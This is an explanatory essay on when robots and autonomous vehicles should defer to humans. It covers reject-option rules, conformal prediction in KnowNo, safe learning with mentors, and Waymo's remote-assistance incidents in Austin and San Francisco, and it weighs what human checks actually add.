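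The helper's reliability can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets *q* vary with time and estimates it from the helper's recent answers. If the nurse's error rate climbs to 4% by the end of the night, the robot's threshold should rise to 4.5%. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, the paper's system consistently outperformed systems that assume the helper's accuracy is constant. However, it can measure the helper's accuracy only on cases it passes on, so if it stops asking a tired nurse, it gets no evidence that the nurse has recovered.

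### What the rule needs

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. If the robot puts its chance of error at 0.3% when the true figure is 3%, it will guess, with an average loss of 30, although asking even the fallible nurse would reduce that to 15. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. This could help if the robot is always overconfident about the same kind of pill. It is less promising for unfamiliar situations, where nobody knows whether the estimates are too high or too low.

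Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. Engineers would need about 600 correct decisions in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, and those decisions would have to resemble the ones the robot will face next.

Somebody also has to set the penalties. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for declining to predict depends on the case. A driverless car needs this because pausing for advice does little harm in an empty car park but may do a great deal in a fast lane.

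Finally, the robot needs enough time to wait for an answer. Suppose each second of waiting adds a penalty of 2 and an answer takes 30 seconds. The total penalty for asking the fallible nurse is then 15 + 60 = 75, so the threshold for asking rises to 7.5%, and a robot with a 5% chance of error should act at once. Delays can also grow when many robots need help at the same time. If 1,000 cars meet the same problem together and 20 people answer their requests, taking 30 seconds for each, the last car waits 25 minutes.

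### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, an influential system for robots that plan with a language model. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers the list as a multiple-choice question. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring letters avoids a bias against long options, since a longer sentence is less probable word by word.
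3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold, which engineers have set in advance by conformal prediction.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person, who either picks one or halts the robot.

One of their examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. To set the threshold, engineers collect 400 scenarios with known right answers and note the score that the model gave the right answer in each. For a target success rate of 85%, they look for a score that the right answer reached in at least 341 of the 400. (Ren and colleagues tightened this slightly, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for one particular set of scenarios.)

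Suppose the score is 0.20, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the remaining options 0.10 in total. Both bowls pass, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given it 0.93, only that option would have passed and the robot would have gone ahead.

For a task with several steps, engineers calibrate on the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

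Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a set level. They adjusted the simpler method so that both chose the right plan equally often.

| Test on a real robot | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
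| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets of 85% in the kitchen and 75% for the toy food, and it asked less than the simpler method. But it still asked in most trials. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, KnowNo still met its kitchen target but asked for help more often, in 86% of trials.

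The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, which is why fewer tasks than plans succeeded. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people picked the wrong option in a tenth of the kitchen trials in which the robot asked a question, the 87% could fall by almost 7 points.

KnowNo also differs from Chow's rule in giving every mistake the same weight. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.81 and the metal one 0.19. Only the plastic bowl passes the threshold, so the robot acts without asking. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is lukewarm soup. If the worst outcome is a fire, a 19% chance of error is far too high, and Chow's rule with the costs from the care home would have the robot ask. Engineers could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but somebody would have to recognise in advance which tasks are dangerous.

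### Unclear requests and missing knowledge

A robot might score two options 0.55 and 0.35 because the person didn't say which bowl they wanted, or because the request was clear but the robot can't tell plastic from metal in dim light. The person can easily settle the first doubt, but if they are in another room, they may know less than the robot about the second. In terms of Chow's rule, *q* is close to zero for questions about the person's own wishes and can be much higher for questions about the scene.

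*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) classifies the reasons for a robot not to answer. The robot may be unable to sense what it needs. The instruction may fit several objects, as "the white cabinet" does in a room with two white cabinets, or depend on an unstated preference. The request may also rest on a false premise, as when someone asks for the cup on the shelf and the shelf is empty.

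Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had language models rate, at each step, their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. If the doubt passed a threshold, the system automatically asked for clarification. In simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail, the F1 score for asking at the right times was on average 73% higher than with a single confidence figure. Some of the gain may come from the automatic trigger, since the models in the comparison had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The tests used text, so they did not cover visual problems such as blurred images.

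*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) applies a similar separation to robots. Its planner distinguishes ambiguous commands from gaps in what the robot can observe, and it can compare sizes or distances, choose at random or ask the person. Choosing at random is often sensible. If somebody asks for a spoon and there are six identical ones, any of them will do, and a question would only be a nuisance.

Taking another sensor reading can be better than asking a question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests vision-language models that must identify why a robot has failed and can ask a scripted helper who is right 80% of the time. In one version, the model can also consult the robot's sensor data for a small penalty. In an invented example, a wrong repair loses 10 points, a question loses 1 and a sensor reading loses 0.5. The robot is 65% sure of the cause, and would be right 78% of the time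 after a reading. On average, acting now loses 3.5 points, asking and following the helper's answer loses 1 + 2 = 3, and acting after a reading loses 0.5 + 2.2 = 2.7, so the robot should take the reading.

The choice of question matters as well. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo doesn't address how to make questions easy to answer. If eight mugs could be the right one and four are blue, asking "Is it blue?" halves the possibilities. Asking whether it weighs more than 300 grams might halve them too, but few people could answer.

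A robot must also be able to use the reply. In a test of the planning system *OntoPlan* (2026), the robot reached the goal in 8 of 10 ambiguous tasks when it got answers from a user, and in 1 of 10 when it got a fixed automatic reply. The sample is tiny, but the difference is too large for chance alone to explain.

General-purpose models have some tendency to ask at the right times without an added mechanism for it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that models placing puzzle pieces ask more as instructions become more ambiguous, but the underlying signal is too weak to trigger questions reliably. For movements, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a separate predictor of when a policy needs an expert's help. Using it raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points over asking at random, with the same number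 of requests. This helps, but the size of the gain suggests that much of the benefit came from getting help at all.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

A robot that asks for help can also learn from the answers and need fewer of them later. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees rely more or less on trial and error instead, which needs no human help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that trial and error works only if later successes can make up for any mistake. If a surgical robot severs an artery, later successful operations can't make up for it.

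*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can find out only by trying one, and it can't undo the choice. A cleverer algorithm can't help, because it would have no more information about which action to choose.

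In their theory, a mentor supplies the information. At each step the robot either acts by itself or asks, and the mentor then demonstrates the right action. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at step *t*, the chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

A robot has to keep its total risk low over a whole task, which is much harder than keeping its average risk per step low. A robot that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a safety failure.

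The robot also needs some way to apply an answer to situations that are not identical. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If *x* is the current situation, x′ an earlier one, and m(x) the mentor's action in *x*, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety from using the old answer instead of the right one, and the right side is a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. If L = 0.02 and the situations are half a unit apart, reusing the old answer adds at most one percentage point of risk.

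Whether this is realistic depends on how the robot measures distance. An officer's raised palm and beckoning hand may differ by only a few pixels but call for opposite actions. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the two scenes would place them far apart. They are right, but much of the judgement must then come from whoever builds the description, or from the data the robot learns it from.

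Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a robot that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions in which the right action varies independently. The robot can't use an answer from one region to choose an action in another, and it never asks about most regions, so it has to guess there.

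The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions. "Brake if anything is closer than some fixed distance" is such a pattern, because a few examples narrow down the distance. The robot mostly follows what it has learned. It asks the mentor when the most similar earlier case supporting its planned action is still too different from the current situation. It also occasionally asks at random, to correct the overall pattern it has learned.

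With *n* for the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the 2025 paper bounds two things by the same expression,

T^(−1/(2n+2)).

As *T* grows, the share of steps on which the robot asks approaches zero, and so does its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

The approach can be extremely slow. After a million steps, the expression is about 3% for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. With ten dimensions, it takes 10²² steps to reach 10%. Robots usually describe a scene with hundreds of numbers or more. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve with time when *n* is large, and suggest that starting from existing data could help a lot. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which is equivalent to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector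 exists.

In a video-game experiment, an agent's success depended partly on how it decided when to ask for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. It collected the coin about 95% of the time, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let agents call a mentor, who took over for the rest of the level, and compared ways of deciding when to call. Sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than calling at random, perhaps because moving a small coin is a subtle change. Calling when the agent's top action had a low probability worked better. So did calling with a fixed chance at every step, which makes a call more likely on levels that are taking too long. This last method works only because running to the wall does no harm, and it would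 be useless if the wrong goal were dangerous.

The theory offers robots a sensible pattern of following the learned policy in familiar situations and asking in unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show that any existing robot can do this safely.

### When stopping is unsafe

A robot may have no mentor to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only follow its existing policy or abstain. They prove that if the agent always acts the first time it meets a situation, however strange, its expected loss can be infinite. Their proposed agent instead acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where the results turn out badly. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can learn safely, and the agent should always abstain.

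These results depend on the assumption that abstaining is always safe. For software this is often nearly true, because an agent that abandons an unsent email usually changes nothing. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But stopping can be unsafe for a robot, because it has mass and momentum and other things keep moving when it stops.

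The assumption that stopping is safe comes closest to being true for a warehouse robot on a level floor. Once the robot stops, it won't run into anybody, and people can walk around it. But stopping can still be dangerous if the robot is carrying a raised load or blocking a fire exit.

Whether a car should stop in a live lane depends on how long it will stand there. Suppose driving on carries a 0.5% risk of a crash, and a stationary car has a 0.1% chance per minute of an equally severe crash from behind. Stopping is then the better choice for waits of up to five minutes. On a dark freeway where the chance is 2% per minute, that limit falls to 15 seconds. But leaving the lane can also be the wrong choice, as it was when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath.

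A drone with rotors can stop in the air, but hovering drains its battery. If it has six minutes of power and the nearest safe landing place is four minutes away, it can wait two minutes for an answer and must then leave. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to circle while it waits. Switching off the motors would make the warehouse robot safe, but it would make the drone with rotors fall. A fixed-wing drone could glide, but it would have to land wherever it could reach within a short distance.

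A surgical robot halfway through a cut may have no safe way to stop. Holding still prevents another wrong cut, but an open vessel keeps bleeding, and breathing moves the tissue against the blade. Pulling the blade out may do more damage than holding it still. The best time to stop is before the cut, when waiting adds a few minutes to the operation. The robot should therefore resolve its uncertainty before each irreversible step, using a stricter threshold than for other steps, and a surgeon should be ready to take over during the step.

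"Stop when uncertain" is therefore a reasonable default only for a robot that can stay where it is without the danger increasing. Other robots need a fallback that suits their surroundings, and they have to make sure they can still use it. The AESOP drone did this by following a path from which it could still reach every landing site.

### Starting with what can be undone

A robot that doesn't know what it is facing can favour responses that it can take back. Roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest, the main ones are:

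| Response | How to undo it | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Speed up again | Fast traffic is close behind |
| Look again | Return to the earlier position | The view won't improve, or moving could hurt someone |
| Retreat | Repeat the same path | The way back is no longer clear |
| Stop | Start again, if the place is still safe | The danger grows while the robot waits |
| Hand over control | Transfer control back after both sides agree on the situation | The person has no time to understand the scene |

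Reversible steps are valuable because they let a robot learn more before it commits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the road ahead is closed, and the penalty is 1,000 for entering a closed road and 40 for stopping. Driving on has an average penalty of 100. If slowing down adds a penalty of 5 but lets the car read the sign in time, the car will have to stop in only a tenth of cases, so the average total is 5 + 4 = 9, far lower than for driving on or stopping at once. But if the car learns nothing by slowing down, as with muddy water, it still has to stop, and the total is 45.

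Handing over control comes last because control is hard to pass back and forth quickly. The person needs time to understand the scene, and meanwhile perhaps nobody is in charge. Uber's test car in Tempe relied on its operator in the final 1.2 seconds, which was far too late. Asking a question is much easier to undo than a handover, because the robot can keep managing its own movements while it waits. It should ask early, while it can still slow down or hold its position.

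The order is only a starting point, since some robots should skip steps. A surgical robot with a blade in tissue should usually hold still before considering retreat, and a car on a freeway can't reverse. The robot should still choose the remaining response with the lowest expected loss.

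## Do the humans who are asked judge better?

When a driverless car asks for help, it hands part of its decision to a person who is usually far away and has a few seconds to answer. That person may know something the car cannot detect, or may only see the same unclear picture.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 the US senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff help with situations that benefit from human judgement, such as an unusual road closure. Motional, a robotaxi company, gave the clearest account of the steps:

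1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends an agent the context and a proposed plan. The agent can use the car's exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage.
4. The car checks the scene again and carries out the suggestion only if it can do so safely.

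Waymo's cars ask human agents questions that range from whether the cabin is clean to which path leads around an obstacle. A car may ask even when it could confidently proceed. It keeps working on the question after asking, and according to Waymo's letter, it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. But for some questions, including those about dark traffic lights, the car waits for the agent.

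Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they can't correct a car that misclassifies a road block as slow traffic and never sends a request.

Most of the companies rule out remote driving. Tesla is the main exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

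### Staffing and response times

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in the Philippines. The table combines the letters with *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office summarises the inquiry.

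| Company | Where the agents work | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |

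Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That research concerns people who steer the car remotely. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no, because the agent needs far longer than that to look at the scene. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" but gives no worst case.

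The inquiry's criticism of secrecy is stronger. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its agents help. Motional came closest, reporting that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. But that share could have fallen because other requests became more common, so it doesn't show that Motional's cars need less help overall.

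### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

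Three cars passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

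The car's first response had been right, and asking a human made the outcome worse. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems likely to be the main reason, because the agents without US licences work abroad and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The agent may have had a poor view of the signals or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, but these are guesses.

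All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but some advice is harder for a car to check. If an agent suggests a path, the car can use its own sensors to check whether anything is in the way. It has less to check against when the agent answers a question of fact, because the answer replaces the information the car was unsure about.

The software still has its own earlier estimate. Suppose it had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents get such questions wrong 1% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1 before the answer. A "No" multiplies them by 0.01/0.99, which leaves a probability of about 8%. If agents are wrong 5% of the time, the probability is 32%. Both are far too high for driving past children when the car could wait a little longer and look again. A car should therefore combine an agent's answer with its own evidence and require more evidence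 for "go" than for "wait".

Later findings have not settled the matter. The NTSB lists its investigation of the case as ongoing, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency is also examining an Austin case from 25 March. NHTSA's query into the school-bus recall is also meant to determine causes, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

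### How often human drivers pass school buses

The five human drivers in Austin were not unusual. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey's estimate that drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses about 39.3 million times a year. The estimate is rough because it is scaled up from a count that bus drivers make on a single day.

Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and illegally pass a school bus once every 84,000 miles. Waymo's cars received one citation for every 1.5 million miles in the autumn of 2025, when their software was faulty. The citation rate is 18 times lower, but bus drivers count every pass they notice, while a citation usually requires a camera or a witness and a willing official. If only one in 18 of Waymo's illegal passes led to a citation, its cars would pass buses illegally as often as human drivers do. Robotaxis also do much of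 their driving in the evening, when school buses aren't running.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman gives a much less favourable estimate in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He roughly calculates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but he doesn't show the calculation. The public figures don't show which estimate is closer, because they don't include the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass illegally.

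Koopman also mentions that only about 2% of drivers ticketed in Austin offend again. A fine changes one driver's behaviour, whereas a weakness in Waymo's software stays in every car until engineers remove it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They managed this more than 7,000 times that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asks a human agent to confirm that it can go.

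Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a fuller account. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

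Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out, so some news reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion.

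SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency believes its count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

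A shortage of agents may not have caused all the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a Waymo spokesperson told LightSource that local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Waymo's later filing mentions only the volume of requests. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

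Cars that kept sending questions were arguably working as their designers intended. But hundreds of them were sending nearly the same question, and agents had to answer each one separately.

### Why shared novelty overloads the helpers

A company normally plans its staffing around requests that have nothing to do with each other. One car meets a fallen branch and another meets a badly parked van, and these seldom happen at the same moment. If each of *N* cars needs help with probability *p* at a given moment, the average number that need help is *Np*. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

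√( N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars' need for help. It is zero if the requests are independent and one if all the cars always need help together.

If 800 cars each need help 1% of the time, an average of 8 need it at once. If their requests are independent, the standard deviation is 2.8, so 17 agents cover the average plus three standard deviations, which is almost always enough. With a correlation of only 0.05, the average is still 8, but the standard deviation is 18, and the same margin requires 62 agents.

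A larger fleet normally makes staffing easier, because random variations partly cancel out. With 1,600 cars and independent requests, the standard deviation falls from 35% to 25% of the average. With the correlation of 0.05, it stays at about 225% however many cars the company adds. A company that has observed only ordinary days would estimate a correlation close to zero and conclude that it has plenty of staff.

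Even a generous margin may be too small during a power cut. If a quarter of the 829 cars in San Francisco had been waiting for an answer at once, there would have been 207 requests, about three for every agent Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

Delays also lead to more requests for help. A waiting car blocks the road, traffic behind it behaves oddly, and other driverless cars request remote assistance because of that traffic. Stanford CIS, the university's internet-law centre, describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis during the power cut. Freeing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

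Waymo's remedies mostly aim to reduce how often cars need to ask for help. Staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives every car there that context. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert. This seems better than hiring enough staff for the worst day, because one person who learns of the power cut can inform all the cars at once. However, somebody has to recognise the shared cause first, and the next cause may not be a power cut. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

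More staff would still help the emergency services, who need to reach a person. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let them reach one within 30 seconds, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) explains. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many agents it has per car or when it would increase capacity, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

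### What research on supervision has found

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. Operators also get less practice, so their skills decline, and they have to step in when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

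She also argued that people can't effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator in Uber's test car in Tempe had to do that kind of monitoring. Waymo's agents don't, because they respond to requests and handle many in a shift. They probably also stay in practice with common requests, but not with rare ones.

But an agent who joins in the middle has to work out the scene first. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long this takes in an experiment published in 2017. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Accuracy improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An agent who answers in two or three seconds may therefore have an incomplete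 picture, especially of how fast other cars are moving.

People can act long before they understand a scene. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies of drivers who took back control from an automated car, Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues found that drivers with five seconds' warning reacted faster than those with seven, but generally drove worse afterwards. These results suggest that the speed of a response is a poor measure of its quality, though the figures apply only loosely to someone at a desk, because these drivers were sitting in the car or a simulator.

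Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They had been told that the instruments were reliable and the aid was not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

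Automation bias does not obviously explain the human's answer in Austin, because the car had stopped and a person deferring to it would have answered "Yes". The bias is a greater danger when a car presents a plan for a person to approve, as Motional's cars do.

Repetition makes people miss things too. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An agent who confirms hundreds of safe crossings may likewise miss the unsafe one. Improving the car's software could make this worse, because unsafe cases may become rarer among its requests.

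None of these experiments tested robotaxi agents, who have training and better tools than students in a laboratory. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, and one mistake is enough to suspend an agent's certification for the task. The company measures how often its agents are correct but does not publish the results. Without their error rate, nobody outside the company can work out the threshold at which a car should ask a fallible agent for help.

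### What people can add

Much of this evidence is about people answering a narrow question in a hurry, but people can do much more when their role allows it.

People can bring knowledge from outside the scene. A San Francisco dispatcher knew which streets the fire engines needed, which no camera on a waiting car could have shown. This supports listening to people who know the place, but an agent in Michigan or the Philippines may have no more information about a San Francisco street than the car has.

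People can also question the goal. An agent asked "May I cross this junction?" can answer correctly 500 times without asking whether the cars should be on the road at all. During the power cut, Waymo's managers decided they should not be, and suspended the service. The mayor had also contacted the company's executives directly. The useful judgement came from people who could see the whole situation and had the authority to change the plan. A traffic break like the one on I-280 calls for the same kind of judgement.

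Humans can also talk with people at the scene. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, a human agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo has a US-based team for collisions and contact with the police. An officer can tell a person that the road will reopen in ten minutes, or that the car should go around the tape just this once, and the person can ask for clarification. When a car is in their way, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals, then use its external speaker and microphone.

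Finally, a person can be held accountable for a decision, which can improve the decision itself. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance. But accountability is fair only if the person had the time, information and power to choose differently. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An agent who has seconds to answer a question someone else worded could easily end up in that position.

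### Information or a signature

A human check adds information only if the person's answer depends on whether the action is safe, beyond what the car already knows. Write *e* for the car's evidence. When an agent approves an action, the odds that it is unsafe are multiplied by

P(approve | unsafe, e) / P(approve | safe, e).

Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the person reviewing it approves 99% of safe plans and 30% of unsafe ones, approval lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If the reviewer instead approves 95% of unsafe plans, approval lowers it only to about 1.9% and mainly serves to put their name on the decision.

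The evidence *e* matters because an agent's general accuracy can be misleading. An agent may reject most unsafe plans in a training test and still approve the ones that look safe to the car, if it and the car rely on the same poor image. The camera and lidar had the same problem at the plastic sheet.

| What the car asks | What the person has | What the answer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the road ahead closed for long? | An officer on the phone | Information |
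| Why are all the lights dark? | News of a power cut | Information, which every car can use |
| Which side of this van is clear? | The car's cameras and experience of similar scenes | Some information, if there is time to look |
| Are this bus's signals active? | The same unclear image for a few seconds | Little, and a wrong answer can do harm |
| May I cross this dark junction, like the last 50? | The same image and a habit of approving | Mostly a signature |

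Requiring a person's signature can still be worthwhile if it makes a company keep records or gives an injured person somebody to question, but it is a poor reason to leave a car stopped in front of an ambulance.

Companies could measure which of these they are getting. They could slip recorded scenes with known answers into an agent's queue, some of them unsafe, and count how many of the unsafe ones the agent catches. They could also count how often an agent's answer changes what the car would have done, and how often the change is for the better. Markey asked all seven companies for the share of sessions in which human input altered the car's plan. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car but declined to give the figure, calling it a trade secret.

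## When is it justified to leave the judgement to the robot?

There is little reason to make a robot wait for a human check that adds no information, but this doesn't make the robot's own judgement good enough. Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people, since many experts cannot explain how they reach their decisions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose quick decisions usually worked. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but in 2009 they gave a joint answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

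### Stable cues and feedback

On their account, intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the expert learned earlier. Such a judgement deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A stock-picker's hunch fails the first, because the share price already reflects any useful public information. In either case, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement deserves trust.

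Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their two conditions, stable cues and feedback on mistakes, apply fairly well to a learned policy because it also recognises patterns without explaining them. Sorting parcels meets both conditions, since labels and box shapes mean the same thing every day and a scanner further down the belt soon detects mistakes. Much of ordinary driving meets them too, because brake lights and lane markings are stable cues and the car records every near miss.

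Stopped school buses meet only the first condition. The flashing lights and stop arm are about as stable as cues can be, but nearly every illegal pass ends without harm, so the outcome doesn't show that passing was a mistake unless somebody labels it as one. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments with misleading feedback. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

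A true one-off fails the second condition because nobody has practised it. Even experienced firefighters had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its structure is unexpectedly damaged. This is a reason to doubt the judgement of human helpers as well as that of robots.

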